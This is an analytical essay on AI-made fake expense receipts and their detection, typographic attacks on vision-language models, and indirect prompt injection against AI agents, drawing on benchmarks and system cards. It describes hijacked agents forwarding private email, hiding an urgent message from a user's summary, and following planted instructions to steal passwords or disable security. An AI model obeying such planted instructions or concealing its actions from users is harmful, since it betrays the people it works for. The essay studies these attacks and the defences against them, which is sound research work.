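Suppose an employee photographs a receipt for a $48 dinner and asks for the money back. Software extracts details such as the restaurant's name, the date and the total. It compares them with the company's rules, perhaps a $60 limit on dinners, and pays the claim or sends it to a manager. Sacra, an investment research firm, describes a similar process at AppZen, which sells software that audits expense claims. AppZen's program reads each receipt, compares the claim with company policy and public data such as exchange rates, and gives the claim a risk score. Human auditors see only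 the exceptions.

Accurate extraction matters because software that reads $48 as $480 may refuse an honest claim or overpay it. But reading a receipt correctly and checking it against policy don't establish that the restaurant issued it. A forged receipt that names a real restaurant and a date during a real business trip can satisfy every rule.

Some products also look for forgery. AppZen checks files for traces of known receipt-making websites, confirms that the merchant exists and sells the items listed, and adds up the figures. The fakes it reports catching include a receipt for a $65 omelette and a buffet bill from a restaurant that has no buffet. Such checks are less likely to catch a fake receipt for an ordinary dinner, although a company can also match the claim to a card payment if there was one.

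### Why accurate reading leads to payment without review

Ramp, an American company that sells corporate cards and expense software, writes in *It's time to rewrite your expense policy for AI* that its AI agents review more than a million expenses a month. Three out of four expenses that comply with policy go through without a human seeing them. Customers decide what the software may approve automatically. Ramp's *Use Policy Agent for approvals* suggests limiting automatic approval by conditions such as particular departments, low-risk merchants or amounts below $1,000.

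Ramp's marketing justifies automatic approval by its accuracy. When Ramp announced the agents, it advertised 99% accuracy in enforcing policy and said that they pass only 10% to 15% of expenses to a person. According to Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview*, early customers cut manual reviews by about 85%. These are a vendor's claims, and they concern whether the software applies the policy correctly. If the policy allows a $48 dinner, approving a well-forged receipt for one could count as a correct decision.

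An example with invented numbers shows why a company might stop reviewing small claims. Suppose a manager's review costs $4 in working time and catches every misreading, and each uncaught misreading costs the company $60. If the software misreads one claim in ten, skipping the review saves $4 a claim but loses an average of $6, so the company keeps the reviews. If the software misreads one claim in 100, the average loss falls to 60 cents, well below the $4 saved.

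Forgery barely affects this decision. If one claim in 1,000 is a $100 forgery and the manager would catch half of them, skipping the review costs another five cents a claim. The review would pay for itself again only if forgeries reached 6.8% of claims. Like the platform that ignored fake reviews, the company decided how much to rely on automatic approval using data from before the forgers responded.

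Forgers gain more from automatic approval if the managers it replaces were good at catching forgeries. In the forger's formula, with r = 0.98, V = 100 and c = 5, removing a manager who catches half of the forgeries raises the expected gain from 44 to 93, while removing one who catches a tenth raises it from 83 to 93.

The second reviewer may be the more realistic one. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) hired three people who had experience reviewing loan applications. Each received a package of bank statements, pay slips and tax forms, and nobody told them that every file was forged. AI agents had replaced the name, address and account numbers in genuine documents but kept the original layout and amounts. The editing left some numbers inconsistent, and the researchers knowingly kept these mistakes.

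Of 132 judgements, only 14 (10.6%) cited real evidence of forgery, and all 14 concerned mismatched numbers. Reviewers flagged 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but only 5 of the 78 that contradicted another file. Some reviewers also complained about odd-looking backgrounds, but the genuine statements had them too. Three reviewers are too few to establish a general detection rate, and they saw no genuine files, so the study can't show how often they would have doubted an honest applicant.

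Many companies never had a person examine every claim. AppZen argues that if a company spot-checks 20% of expenses, employees see an 80% chance of getting away with fraud. The chance is higher if the checkers miss some fakes. A program that examines every claim and catches 25% of forgeries would stop more of them than perfect checks on 20% of claims. So automation can reduce the payoff of forgery if the software a company buys can both read receipts and detect some forgeries.

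### What AppZen's figures show

The most widely quoted figures on AI-made receipts come from AppZen. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that these receipts rose from 0% of the fraudulent documents AppZen flagged in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. Fox Business's *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* gave a figure of 14% for September 2025. The 70.8% figure is based on 1,471 receipts from 745 employees at 174 companies. They were worth $148,143 in total, or about $100 each, compared with $182 for older fakes made from templates.

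The percentages describe how people made the fakes that AppZen caught, but they don't show that fraud increased. Suppose AppZen caught 100 fakes in the first month, all made from templates. A later AI share of 71% could mean 242 AI fakes and the same 100 template fakes, which would more than triple the total, or 71 AI fakes and 29 template fakes, which would leave it unchanged. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) suggests growth in its headline, but its summary describes AI overtaking templates as the main way to fake a receipt.

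The initial 0% may be partly because AppZen's software missed some fakes at the time. AppZen also sells fraud detection, so it benefits if customers are alarmed. But its co-founder and chief technology officer was more restrained than many headlines, telling Treasury News Network that fakes were still "an extremely small percentage of all receipts submitted by employees" (*Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*).

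He also called the fraud "deliberately sized to slip under most companies' auto-approval thresholds." If true, this would be good evidence that unattended approval attracts forgers, but the average amounts don't establish it. Both $100 and $182 are far below the $1,000 in Ramp's example, and someone who forges lunch receipts will produce small ones whatever the threshold is. A cluster of fakes just below each company's own limit would be better evidence.

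The individual cases are more suggestive. One employee submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50, and another person's fakes totaled $12,900. At one very large company, the repeat offender rate was 41%. People who keep submitting fakes were presumably reimbursed for earlier ones. However, they give the software more chances to catch them, so they will be over-represented among the people AppZen found.

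### What employees admit

Emburse, which sells expense software, reports a survey of 2,000 workers in the United States and Britain in *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026). In the American half, 40% said they had used AI to make a fake receipt. Its *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI to Generate* gives 29% for Britain, where the published wording was broader and included manipulating a receipt. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* puts the overall figure at 34%.

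Published accounts of the survey disagree about what these people did. PYMNTS reports that 19% invented a purchase, 15% inflated a real one and 6% recreated a lost receipt. It calls these shares of the employees who had faked a receipt, but they add up to 40%, so they are probably shares of all American respondents. Emburse itself says the 19% claimed more than they had spent on a purchase. CPA Practice Advisor's *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI to Make Fake Expense* says 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools for faking receipts, which seems high enough to cast some doubt on the other answers.

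The survey is also hard to reconcile with AppZen's count. Suppose, conservatively, that the 174 companies averaged 1,000 employees who claim expenses. If 34% of those employees had made a fake receipt with AI, that would be about 59,000 people, and AppZen caught 745, or about one in 80. AppZen may miss nearly all of them, the survey may overstate the problem, or both. Some of the people surveyed may also have made a fake before AppZen's count began or never submitted it.

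A third vendor, the expense software company SAP Concur, reports in Accounting Today that 67% of chief financial officers in its survey thought employees were likely to be falsifying expenses with AI, and one in ten respondents said they knew it was happening. The company also says that most incorrect claims are honest mistakes.

Fraud examiners collect broader data, but it is poorly suited to studying small receipts. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, about a thousand times the average AI-made receipt. A typical fraud went undetected for 12 months, and according to the accounting firm PBMares, investigators closed all the cases between January 2024 and September 2025. Many of the frauds must therefore have begun before AI-made receipts were common.

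### Can software recognise a fake receipt?

Better perception can help detect fake receipts. In *GPT4o-Receipt*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested five vision-language models on 935 receipts made by OpenAI's image generator and 300 genuine ones. They also asked 30 people to rate how realistic the receipts looked on a five-point scale, and counted a rating of three or less as a vote for "fake".

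| Reader | Fakes caught | Genuine receipts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| People | 77.0% | 12.0% |

People were better than any model at seeing which receipts looked wrong, but the two best models had another clue. The image generator drew plausible prices without adding them up, and Claude reported an incorrect sum on 97.2% of the fakes. A model has to read every price correctly to find such an error, so in this case reading and detection improve together. (The people had no real chance to do the same, since the researchers asked them only about appearance and they typically spent 14 seconds on each receipt.)

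This advantage will shrink as generators get better at arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect by ignoring detections that relied on arithmetic alone. Claude's F1 score, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flagged receipts that are fake, fell from 0.975 to 0.918. They call the best models surprisingly resilient, but three quarters of the receipts in the collection were fake, so a program that flagged every receipt would score 0.862. That is higher than Gemini's score of 0.840 without arithmetic.

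Results on newer forgeries are worse. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can't Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 documents in which OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 had replaced a small area, such as a total or a date. People identified the fakes correctly 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing. The model accepted about 85% of its own fakes.

Much of this research has links to companies that sell detection. Simiao Ren of Scam.ai, for example, is an author of both the loan study and the receipt study. But Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), who work at Chinese universities and the technology company Baidu, also found in *Beyond Natural Images* that detectors struggle with documents. They took 545 photographs of documents and 545 of other scenes, and made AI versions of both in the same way. They set each detector to accept 95% of genuine pictures. One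 of the best, DDA, caught 72.7% of the fake scenes but 59.4% of the fake documents. Another, B-Free, caught 65.3% of the fake scenes and 51.5% of the fake documents.

Fu and colleagues attribute the gap to the blank space in documents. Traces of AI generation are easier to find in areas with a lot of text, and many detectors examine only the centre of a picture, which may be mostly blank on a receipt. Training the detectors on documents narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Specialised training also helps vision-language models. *DocShield* (2026) reports a purpose-built detector that scored 79.8% on a test of altered text, against 56.4% for the general-purpose GPT-4o.

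As with morphs, false alarms can far outnumber real forgeries, so even a good detector may cost more than it saves. Suppose ten of 10,000 claims are $100 forgeries and reviewing a flagged claim costs $4, as before. At the rates in the table, Claude would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 700 honest claims, so the company would spend roughly $2,800 on reviews to save just under $1,000. With Gemini, it would spend about $950 to save about $800. These sums leave out deterrence, which could justify the expense, but they also assume that the reviewer recognises every flagged forgery, which the loan study gives little reason to expect.

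### Cheaper forgery or better reading?

AI has also made receipts easier to forge, which explains AppZen's figures better than improvements in how well software reads receipts. Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting*, note that forgers used to work by hand or with basic image editors. The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* that GPT-4o could produce convincing documents in seconds. OpenAI released that image generator in late March 2025, just as AppZen's series begins. Expense software can read template fakes as easily as AI fakes, so better reading gives forgers no reason to switch from templates to AI.

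Cheaper forgery could also explain why the newer fakes are for smaller amounts. A forgery is worth attempting when r(1 − d)V is greater than c. If r(1 − d) is 0.8 and a fake costs $20 in time and trouble, only claims above $25 are worth forging. If the cost falls to $2, claims above $2.50 are worth forging too. The average fake claim then becomes smaller even if no company changes how it approves claims.

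However, faking receipts was already fairly easy. AppZen says that four template websites produced more than 3.5 million fake receipts in six months, although it doesn't say how many of them were submitted to employers. Emburse's data also suggest that dishonesty has grown more slowly than the use of AI. According to CPA Practice Advisor, 27% of American employees admitted passing off personal purchases as business expenses, only slightly more than in a similar survey in 2024. Some people who already faked expenses may have switched to AI.

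Unattended approval may still have an effect. It would show up in the total number of fakes, including those made from templates, but AppZen's percentages don't reveal that total. Both explanations can also be true at once, since a forger with a free tool still needs a company that will pay.

Companies adopted automatic approval at different times, but new image generators reached everyone at about the same time. Researchers could therefore separate the explanations by counting fakes per 100,000 claims at each company before and after it switched to automatic approval, and comparing the change with that at companies that hadn't yet switched. Fakes should rise by similar amounts in both groups if easier forgery explains the whole increase, but more at the companies that switched if reliance on automatic approval matters. Researchers could also check what happens when a company raises its limit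 for automatic approval from, say, $75 to $200. Forgers who know the limit should start submitting larger claims, whereas easier forgery alone would not lead them to do so at that moment.

Both tests need a count of fakes that doesn't depend on the company's own detector, because approval software may come with a better detector, and the company would then find more fakes for that reason alone. Auditors could get such a count by drawing a random sample of paid claims and asking the merchants whether each sale took place. If fakes are as rare as AppZen says, the sample would have to be large. With one fake in 1,000 claims, checking 10,000 would find only about ten.

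## Misleading words placed inside pictures

A typographic attack puts a misleading word in a photograph to fool a model. It works only if the model can read the word, just as a forged receipt works only if payment software can read the amount. But the photograph also shows the real object, which the model can check the word against. In several tests, the models that read best were also among the hardest to mislead, so reading ability alone doesn't determine how vulnerable a model is.

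### The apple labelled "iPod"

In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Two months later, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP could identify an object by a written label rather than by its appearance. According to The Decoder, CLIP mistook an apple for an iPod when the picture included a handwritten "iPod" note.

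The researchers also added words to 1,000 ordinary photographs. The word "trash" made a classifier built on CLIP label 95.4% of them as waste containers. "Shark" worked on 62.2%, and "meow", meant to suggest a Siamese cat, worked on 46.5%. The words changed only about 8% of the pixels. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* attributes the weakness to CLIP's ability to read text robustly, and notes that an attacker needs only pen and paper.

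CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like coordinates. Training moves the embeddings of a picture and its caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the photograph's.

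Captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as the name on a shop sign, so this training probably rewarded the model for reading text. A pizza and the written word "pizza" therefore both move a picture's embedding towards the caption "pizza". In one published example, the word outweighed the animal in a picture of a chihuahua with "pizza" written across it, and the model gave pizza a probability of 83.7% and chihuahua 1.5%.

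CLIP's embedding of a mislabelled photograph may still contain the right answer. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave CLIP captions that described both the object and the writing, such as a cat with the word "dog" written on it. These captions raised accuracy on mislabelled photographs by 30% for a smaller version of CLIP and 58% for a larger one, compared with captions that named only a cat or a dog. So much of the original problem came from using captions that didn't account for a misleading label. But the researchers knew which word to put in the captions, whereas software in everyday use would have to read it first.

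A wrong caption is of little use to an attacker unless somebody acts on it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies household robots, which could handle the wrong object because of a printed sticker.

### Do larger models resist better?

Vision-language models often combine an image encoder like CLIP's with a large language model. In 2024, Cheng and colleagues tested two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, by printing a wrong answer in each picture and asking about objects, colours, numbers and everyday knowledge. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy fell by about 42 percentage points and InstructBLIP's by 27. When LLaVA-1.5 only had to name an object, its accuracy fell from 97.8% to 35.6%. *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024) showed that a model could write the misleading text itself.

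Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, compared many more models. They photographed objects next to sticky notes with an unrelated handwritten word, 1,162 pictures in all, and asked each model to choose between the object and the word. They then covered the writing and asked again. The table shows some of the results. (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.)

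| Model | Correct, writing covered | Correct, misleading word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 98% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 99% | 58% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34B | 99% | 85% |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 97% | 58% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99% | 52% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97% | 82% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 99% | 71% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% |

The largest model in each family resisted the misleading words best. Westerhoff and colleagues also found that a larger language model improved scores on separate tests of reading text in images. Better reading alone should have made the largest models easier to mislead, so other factors must matter too. But size isn't a reliable guide, because the middle Gemma model did worse than the smallest, and the 90B Llama model did worse than a LLaVA model less than half its size.

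Among 99 CLIP-style encoders without a large language model, accuracy fell by 26 points on average, and size made no visible difference. Training data mattered much more. Encoders of one design scored between 68% and 92% on the mislabelled photographs, depending on their training data.

One comparison suggests that finer vision can help an attacker. These encoders divide a picture into square patches, and smaller patches may make writing easier to read. Of two encoders trained on the same data, the one with 32-pixel-wide patches classified 74.7% of the mislabelled photographs correctly, and the one with 16-pixel patches classified 69.2% correctly. But a much larger encoder with 14-pixel patches scored 70.9%, so accuracy did not consistently fall as patches got smaller.

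### How legible the words must be

In *Reading Between the Pixels* (April 2026), Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg of the technology company Cisco measured how legibility affects attacks that use text as an instruction. They turned 1,000 harmful requests into pictures of black text on a white background, in twelve font sizes, and told four models to follow the text. They counted an attack as successful if the reply contained anything useful for the harmful purpose. For the three commercial models, they had switched off the provider's safety filters. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded for some of the font sizes and for the same requests as typed text.

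| Model | 6 pixels | 8 pixels | 10 pixels | 20 pixels | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 3.5% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 10.5% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 67.9% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 40.8% | 43.1% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

The attacks mostly failed at 6 pixels and stopped improving at about 10. Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two embedding models to measure the distance between each picture of text and the same text typed in. The greater the distance, the less often the attack worked. Across font sizes, the correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.71 to −0.93, where −1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

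Most of this correlation seems to come from the smallest text. Without the 6- and 8-pixel sizes, the published averages for one of the embedding models give a correlation of about −0.6 for Qwen3-VL, weak ones for GPT-4o and Mistral, and +0.8 for Claude. So the distance between picture and text predicts whether a model can read the words at all much better than it predicts what happens when the model can read them.

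Blurring and rotating the pictures gave similar results, with exceptions. Heavy blur reduced Claude's rate from 18.0% to 0.7%. Tilting the text by 30 degrees roughly halved the rates for Claude and Mistral but left GPT-4o's unchanged. Of the eight correlations across such distortions, one for GPT-4o narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

The experiment varied the text, not how well the models could see, so it is only indirect evidence about better perception. A model that sees finer detail would presumably be open to attacks in smaller or fainter text, which people are more likely to overlook. Faint text already misled models of LLaVA-1.5's generation. Cheng and colleagues found that words at only 20% opacity reduced accuracy by 16.6 points.

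### When people and models read different words

A person who checks a picture may see it differently from the model. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images that each contained two texts in the same place, one drawn in thin outlines and the other in soft shading. Ten people each saw a fifth of the images, and they read both texts completely in 96.0% of cases.

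Six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic read the outlined text in 80% to 99.7% of images, but none read the shaded text in more than 1%, even when the researchers explained where to look. Shrinking the images to 64 by 64 pixels removed the outlines. Neither people nor models could then read the outlined text, but the models read the shaded text almost perfectly.

A reviewer who sees a small preview could therefore approve one sentence while the model, given the full-size picture, acts on another. Even a reviewer who sees both texts may take the shaded one for the real message. In the forger's formula, d would then be lower than the company expects, even though someone looked at the picture. The study tested only transcription, with one style of lettering, and did not test whether a model would act on either text.

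### Description, evidence or command

A typographic attack needs legible text, but legibility alone doesn't make it succeed. At 20 pixels, Mistral gave useful answers to harmful requests almost ten times as often as GPT-4o did. GPT-4o was far more likely to comply when the same request arrived as typed text, which suggests that something other than its ability to read the image limited its compliance.

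The meaning of the words matters too. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested two models on 600 pictures with misleading text, and they averaged 57% correct. Changing how the text looked, for example by tilting it slightly or using another font, raised this to only 65%. Changing or destroying its meaning raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on the original pictures. The gap between 65% and 87% overstates the role of meaning as opposed to legibility, because some of the changes to meaning deleted the words or turned them into gibberish.

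In a further experiment, Lu and colleagues kept the text readable but replaced the misleading words with others that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question. For example, "green" is relevant to a question about the colour of a cloth. Irrelevant words had almost no effect. With relevant words, accuracy was 10 to 12 points higher when the words fitted the picture than when they contradicted it. The weak effect of irrelevant words offers little protection where the question is always the same, as in checking what a product is, because an attacker who can guess the question will choose relevant words.

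The prompt also affects whether a model treats the words as part of the scene or as the answer. When Cheng and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the picture in detail before answering, the misleading text lowered its accuracy by about 18 points instead of 42. A description lets the model mention both the apple and a note on it with the word "iPod".

Sometimes the words in a picture are the best evidence of what it shows. Two white pills can look identical, and a pharmacist relies on the label to tell them apart. A model that always favored an object's appearance over the writing would make mistakes in such cases. As with the source labels attached to medical images, how much weight to give the words depends on who wrote them, and the picture alone usually doesn't show that.

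Words in an image can also act as commands. In 2023 Willison, who writes a blog about software, shared an example in which a user asked GPT-4V to describe an image. The image contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed it. This is the visual form of the hidden instructions that AI agents read in emails and web pages. The Cisco study tested a different failure, because its users had asked the models to follow the text. A low attack success rate in that study shows that a model refuses harmful requests, but not that it can distinguish a stranger's words from its user's.

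### Protecting a model that still has to read

The simplest defence is to make a model worse at reading. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified and suppressed the parts of an image encoder that respond mainly to text. On one set of photographs with misleading labels, this raised the average accuracy of five CLIP models from 55% to 72%, while lowering accuracy on ordinary photographs by about one point or less. This works well for software that only sorts pictures by object, but not for software that also reads receipts. In larger vision-language models, the same approach did little harm to ordinary answers but improved accuracy under attack by less than two points.

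Lu and colleagues' system, QuISE, edits the picture and leaves the model unchanged. It prompts the model to list the words that might influence its answer, then makes two versions of the picture, each with different irrelevant words in their place. If the model gives the same answer for both versions, QuISE accepts that answer. If the answers differ, QuISE assumes the question was about the words and keeps the model's answer to the original picture. Across four models, this corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by misleading text and made about 1% or less of the right answers wrong.

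This defense slows processing, because each picture requires several extra calls to the model, and it causes some loss of reading ability. On pictures where the answer really was in the text, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal performance. Deleting the suspicious words worked slightly better against attacks but preserved much less of the ability to read. Asking a model to inspect suspicious text before answering preserved more of that ability but corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors.

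Another option is to tell the encoder what to look for. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that represents either the object or the text, depending on a written instruction. The encoder keeps both abilities, but somebody has to know in advance which one to use for a given picture.

All of these defences rely on the picture contradicting the words. A model asked to identify an object can ignore a false label, but if it is asked for the total shown on a receipt, the forged figure is the correct answer. QuISE would get two different answers from its edited versions, fall back on the original and report the forged total.

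## Hidden instructions in what AI agents read

An instruction hidden in an email or a web page can change what an AI agent does, such as which files it sends and to whom. Early tests of this attack, called indirect prompt injection, suggested that more capable models were easier to hijack. Larger tests in 2026 found only a weak link between capability and vulnerability, with more capable models if anything harder to hijack. Training and added safeguards made much more difference than capability.

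Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, its report on pre-release testing, describes a typical case. An agent is summarising a user's inbox when hidden text in an email makes it forward a month of internal messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand people without knowing any of them. This makes c in the forger's formula close to zero for each attempt, so even a very low success rate can be profitable.

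### Early evidence that stronger models obeyed more

In *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie and colleagues collected tasks on which language models got worse as they got larger. One task tested prompt injection by asking models to repeat sentences without following any instructions they contained. The researchers measured loss, which is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Loss fell as models grew, then rose again as the largest ones began to obey the injected text.

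A model has to recognise an instruction before it can follow it, just as CLIP had to read the word "iPod" before the word could mislead it. This may explain why the problem appeared only once models reached a certain size.

A year later, Debenedetti and colleagues built *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of tests in which agents use tools for jobs such as email and banking, where some of the data the tools return contains planted instructions. More capable models tended to be easier to attack. The researchers suggested this was because weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after the planted text had diverted them.

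Suppose a small model follows 60% of planted instructions but can complete only 20% of the tasks they describe, so attacks on it succeed 12% of the time. A larger model follows only 30% of planted instructions but can complete 90% of the tasks, so attacks on it succeed 27% of the time. The larger model looks more than twice as vulnerable, although it follows planted instructions half as often.

A company choosing between these two models would still be safer with the small one, but that safety is accidental and the next upgrade may remove it. Researchers who want to know whether capability makes models more obedient need to separate a model's willingness to follow a planted instruction from its ability to carry it out. They could first ask each model openly to do the attacker's tasks, then plant only the ones that every model can complete.

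### Two large comparisons

Dziemian and colleagues analysed a public competition that Gray Swan, a security company, ran with several AI developers and government institutes from Britain and the United States. The 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, without knowing which model they were attacking.

An attack usually succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email could get an assistant to mark an urgent message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and have no reason to investigate. This concealment lowers d in the forger's formula. It may also make attacks on capable models more likely to succeed, because the agent has to write a convincing reply.

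Even so, attacks succeeded slightly less often against the more capable models. The correlation between capability and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with only 13 models (p = 0.3). Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was highly capable but also the most vulnerable, and 0.5% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, another leading model.

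Some of these differences may come from how the test was run. Participants could choose which models and scenarios to work on, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. The organisers also turned off extended reasoning in most models but left it on in three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*INFUSE*, from October 2026, reports a similar correlation from a different kind of test. Its 19 models worked as agents on 40 long computing tasks, such as fixing a bug or setting up a server, and could run any command inside an isolated environment. The researchers planted instructions in file names, file contents, settings, archives and program output. These included instructions to steal passwords, disable security settings and install unverified software.

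Attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. A model's attack success rate had a correlation of −0.28 with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

That 19.6% comes from an AI judge, which counted an attack as successful if the planted text influenced the agent's actions. A second scorer checked for evidence such as a changed file or a connection to the attacker's server, and found success in 15.4% of runs. Part of the gap may be runs in which the agent followed the planted instructions but failed to complete them. The two scorers may also have disagreed about some runs.

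The models refused outright in at most 1% of runs. For most failed attacks, it is therefore unclear whether the model recognised the hidden instructions as an attack, overlooked them or was unable to carry them out.

Models that took more steps on ordinary tasks were more vulnerable, with a correlation of about 0.50, and the number of steps predicted vulnerability better than test scores did. Within a single model, longer runs were no riskier than short ones, so the cause is more likely to be something else about models that take many steps than greater exposure to planted text.

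Neither study can rule out a real link between capability and vulnerability. By the usual formula, a correlation of −0.31 among 13 models is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to +0.3. For *INFUSE*, the range is about −0.65 to +0.2. Differences in how companies train their models could also hide an effect of capability in either direction. The two studies are evidence against the strong claim that better models are generally much easier to hijack, because that would require a large positive correlation.

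### Training a model to ignore the wrong instructions

*Meta SecAlign* (2025) compared three of Meta's Llama models, which removes some of the differences between companies. Before any defensive training, the strongest model was the most vulnerable, as in AgentDojo. The researchers then trained the models on examples with instructions planted in the data, rewarding answers that followed the user's request over those that followed the planted text. Attacks then succeeded less often against all three.

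So greater capability may raise the risk when a model hasn't been trained to recognize whose instructions to follow. Such training can lower the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Participants in Gray Swan's competition found successful attacks on all 13 models, including a SecAlign model with 70 billion parameters.

Claude models changed even more between generations. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that without added safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 80.41% of cases against Opus 4.6 and 55.41% against the less capable Sonnet 4.6. They succeeded in 0.68% of cases against Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model as of April 2026.

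The three figures together don't support the conclusion that capability makes hijacking easier, though that would be a reasonable conclusion from the first two alone. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from defensive training, because the models differ in many other ways and the attacks may have suited the older models better.

Letting a model reason for longer before it answers seems to help it resist attacks, with exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found this benefit in smaller open models. But when attackers had access to the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less secure, because a longer chain has more places where something can go wrong. Agents that use tools in the middle of their reasoning may be exposed in this way even if the user never sees the reasoning.

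Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 also had mixed results. In computer use, where the agent works through a screen with a mouse and keyboard, reasoning cut the share of successful attacks from 3.57% to 0.18% for Opus 5 and from 4.86% to 2.25% for Sonnet 5. Against a strong attacker in coding tasks, Sonnet 5's rate fell from 40.30% to 19.47% with reasoning, but Opus 5's rose from 84.94% to 90.93%. Earlier published comparisons for this generation are unreliable because Gray Swan later discovered that many runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking.

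### Four Claude models, five tests

The Fable 5.1 system card, from September 2026, tests several models of the same generation on the same attacks. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, its most capable model to date. The Sonnet 5 system card describes the Opus and Mythos classes as more capable than Sonnet 5. If capability made models easier to hijack, Sonnet 5 should resist the attacks best in every test.

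The table shows results with reasoning turned on and without safeguards against prompt injection. The first column gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, and the others give the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark | Coding, older attacker | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 9.26% | 56.87% | 0.07% | 2.64% |
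| Opus 5 | 4.8% | 2.68% | 90.93% | 0.18% | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | 6.5% | 9.70% | 86.87% | 2.50% | 6.04% |
| Sonnet 5 | not given | 0.3% | 19.47% | 2.25% | 0.28% |

Gray Swan's benchmark uses 1,804 attacks from its public competitions, chosen because they worked on several models. The coding and computer-use tests used an attack program called Shade, which learns from its failures and got 200 attempts at each scenario. In the browser test, people wrote attacks that worked on the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then tried them on the newer models.

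Sonnet 5 did best in both coding tests and in the browser, which fits the idea that more capable models are easier to exploit. But it did far worse than Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in computer use, and Fable 5.1 matched or beat its predecessor, Fable 5, in every column. The rankings vary too much between tests for any one column to settle the question.

### An older model answered many of the requests

The coding results are particularly hard to interpret because Fable 5.1 often didn't produce the answer. Anthropic runs filters that screen for dangerous requests about hacking and biology. Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answers any request to Fable 5.1 that the hacking filter flags. Anthropic included these substitutions in its tests for the first time because users get them too.

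With the older coding attacker, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and 9.77% of those attacks succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 369 itself, and none succeeded. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests. All the successful attacks were among these, which implies that nearly nine in ten of them succeeded. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

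Sonnet 5 had no such substitute in the older coding test, so its advantage over Fable 5.1 there is mostly an advantage over Opus 4.8. The result is weak evidence about whether capability makes a model easier to hijack.

Fable 5.1 isn't necessarily immune. The filter diverted requests that looked like hacking, and an instruction to steal passwords from a coding project may look more like hacking than a subtler one does. The 2,826 requests may have contained the weaker attacks, or different kinds of task. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also used the substitute, but some attacks succeeded against those models directly, so the filter doesn't explain all their failures.

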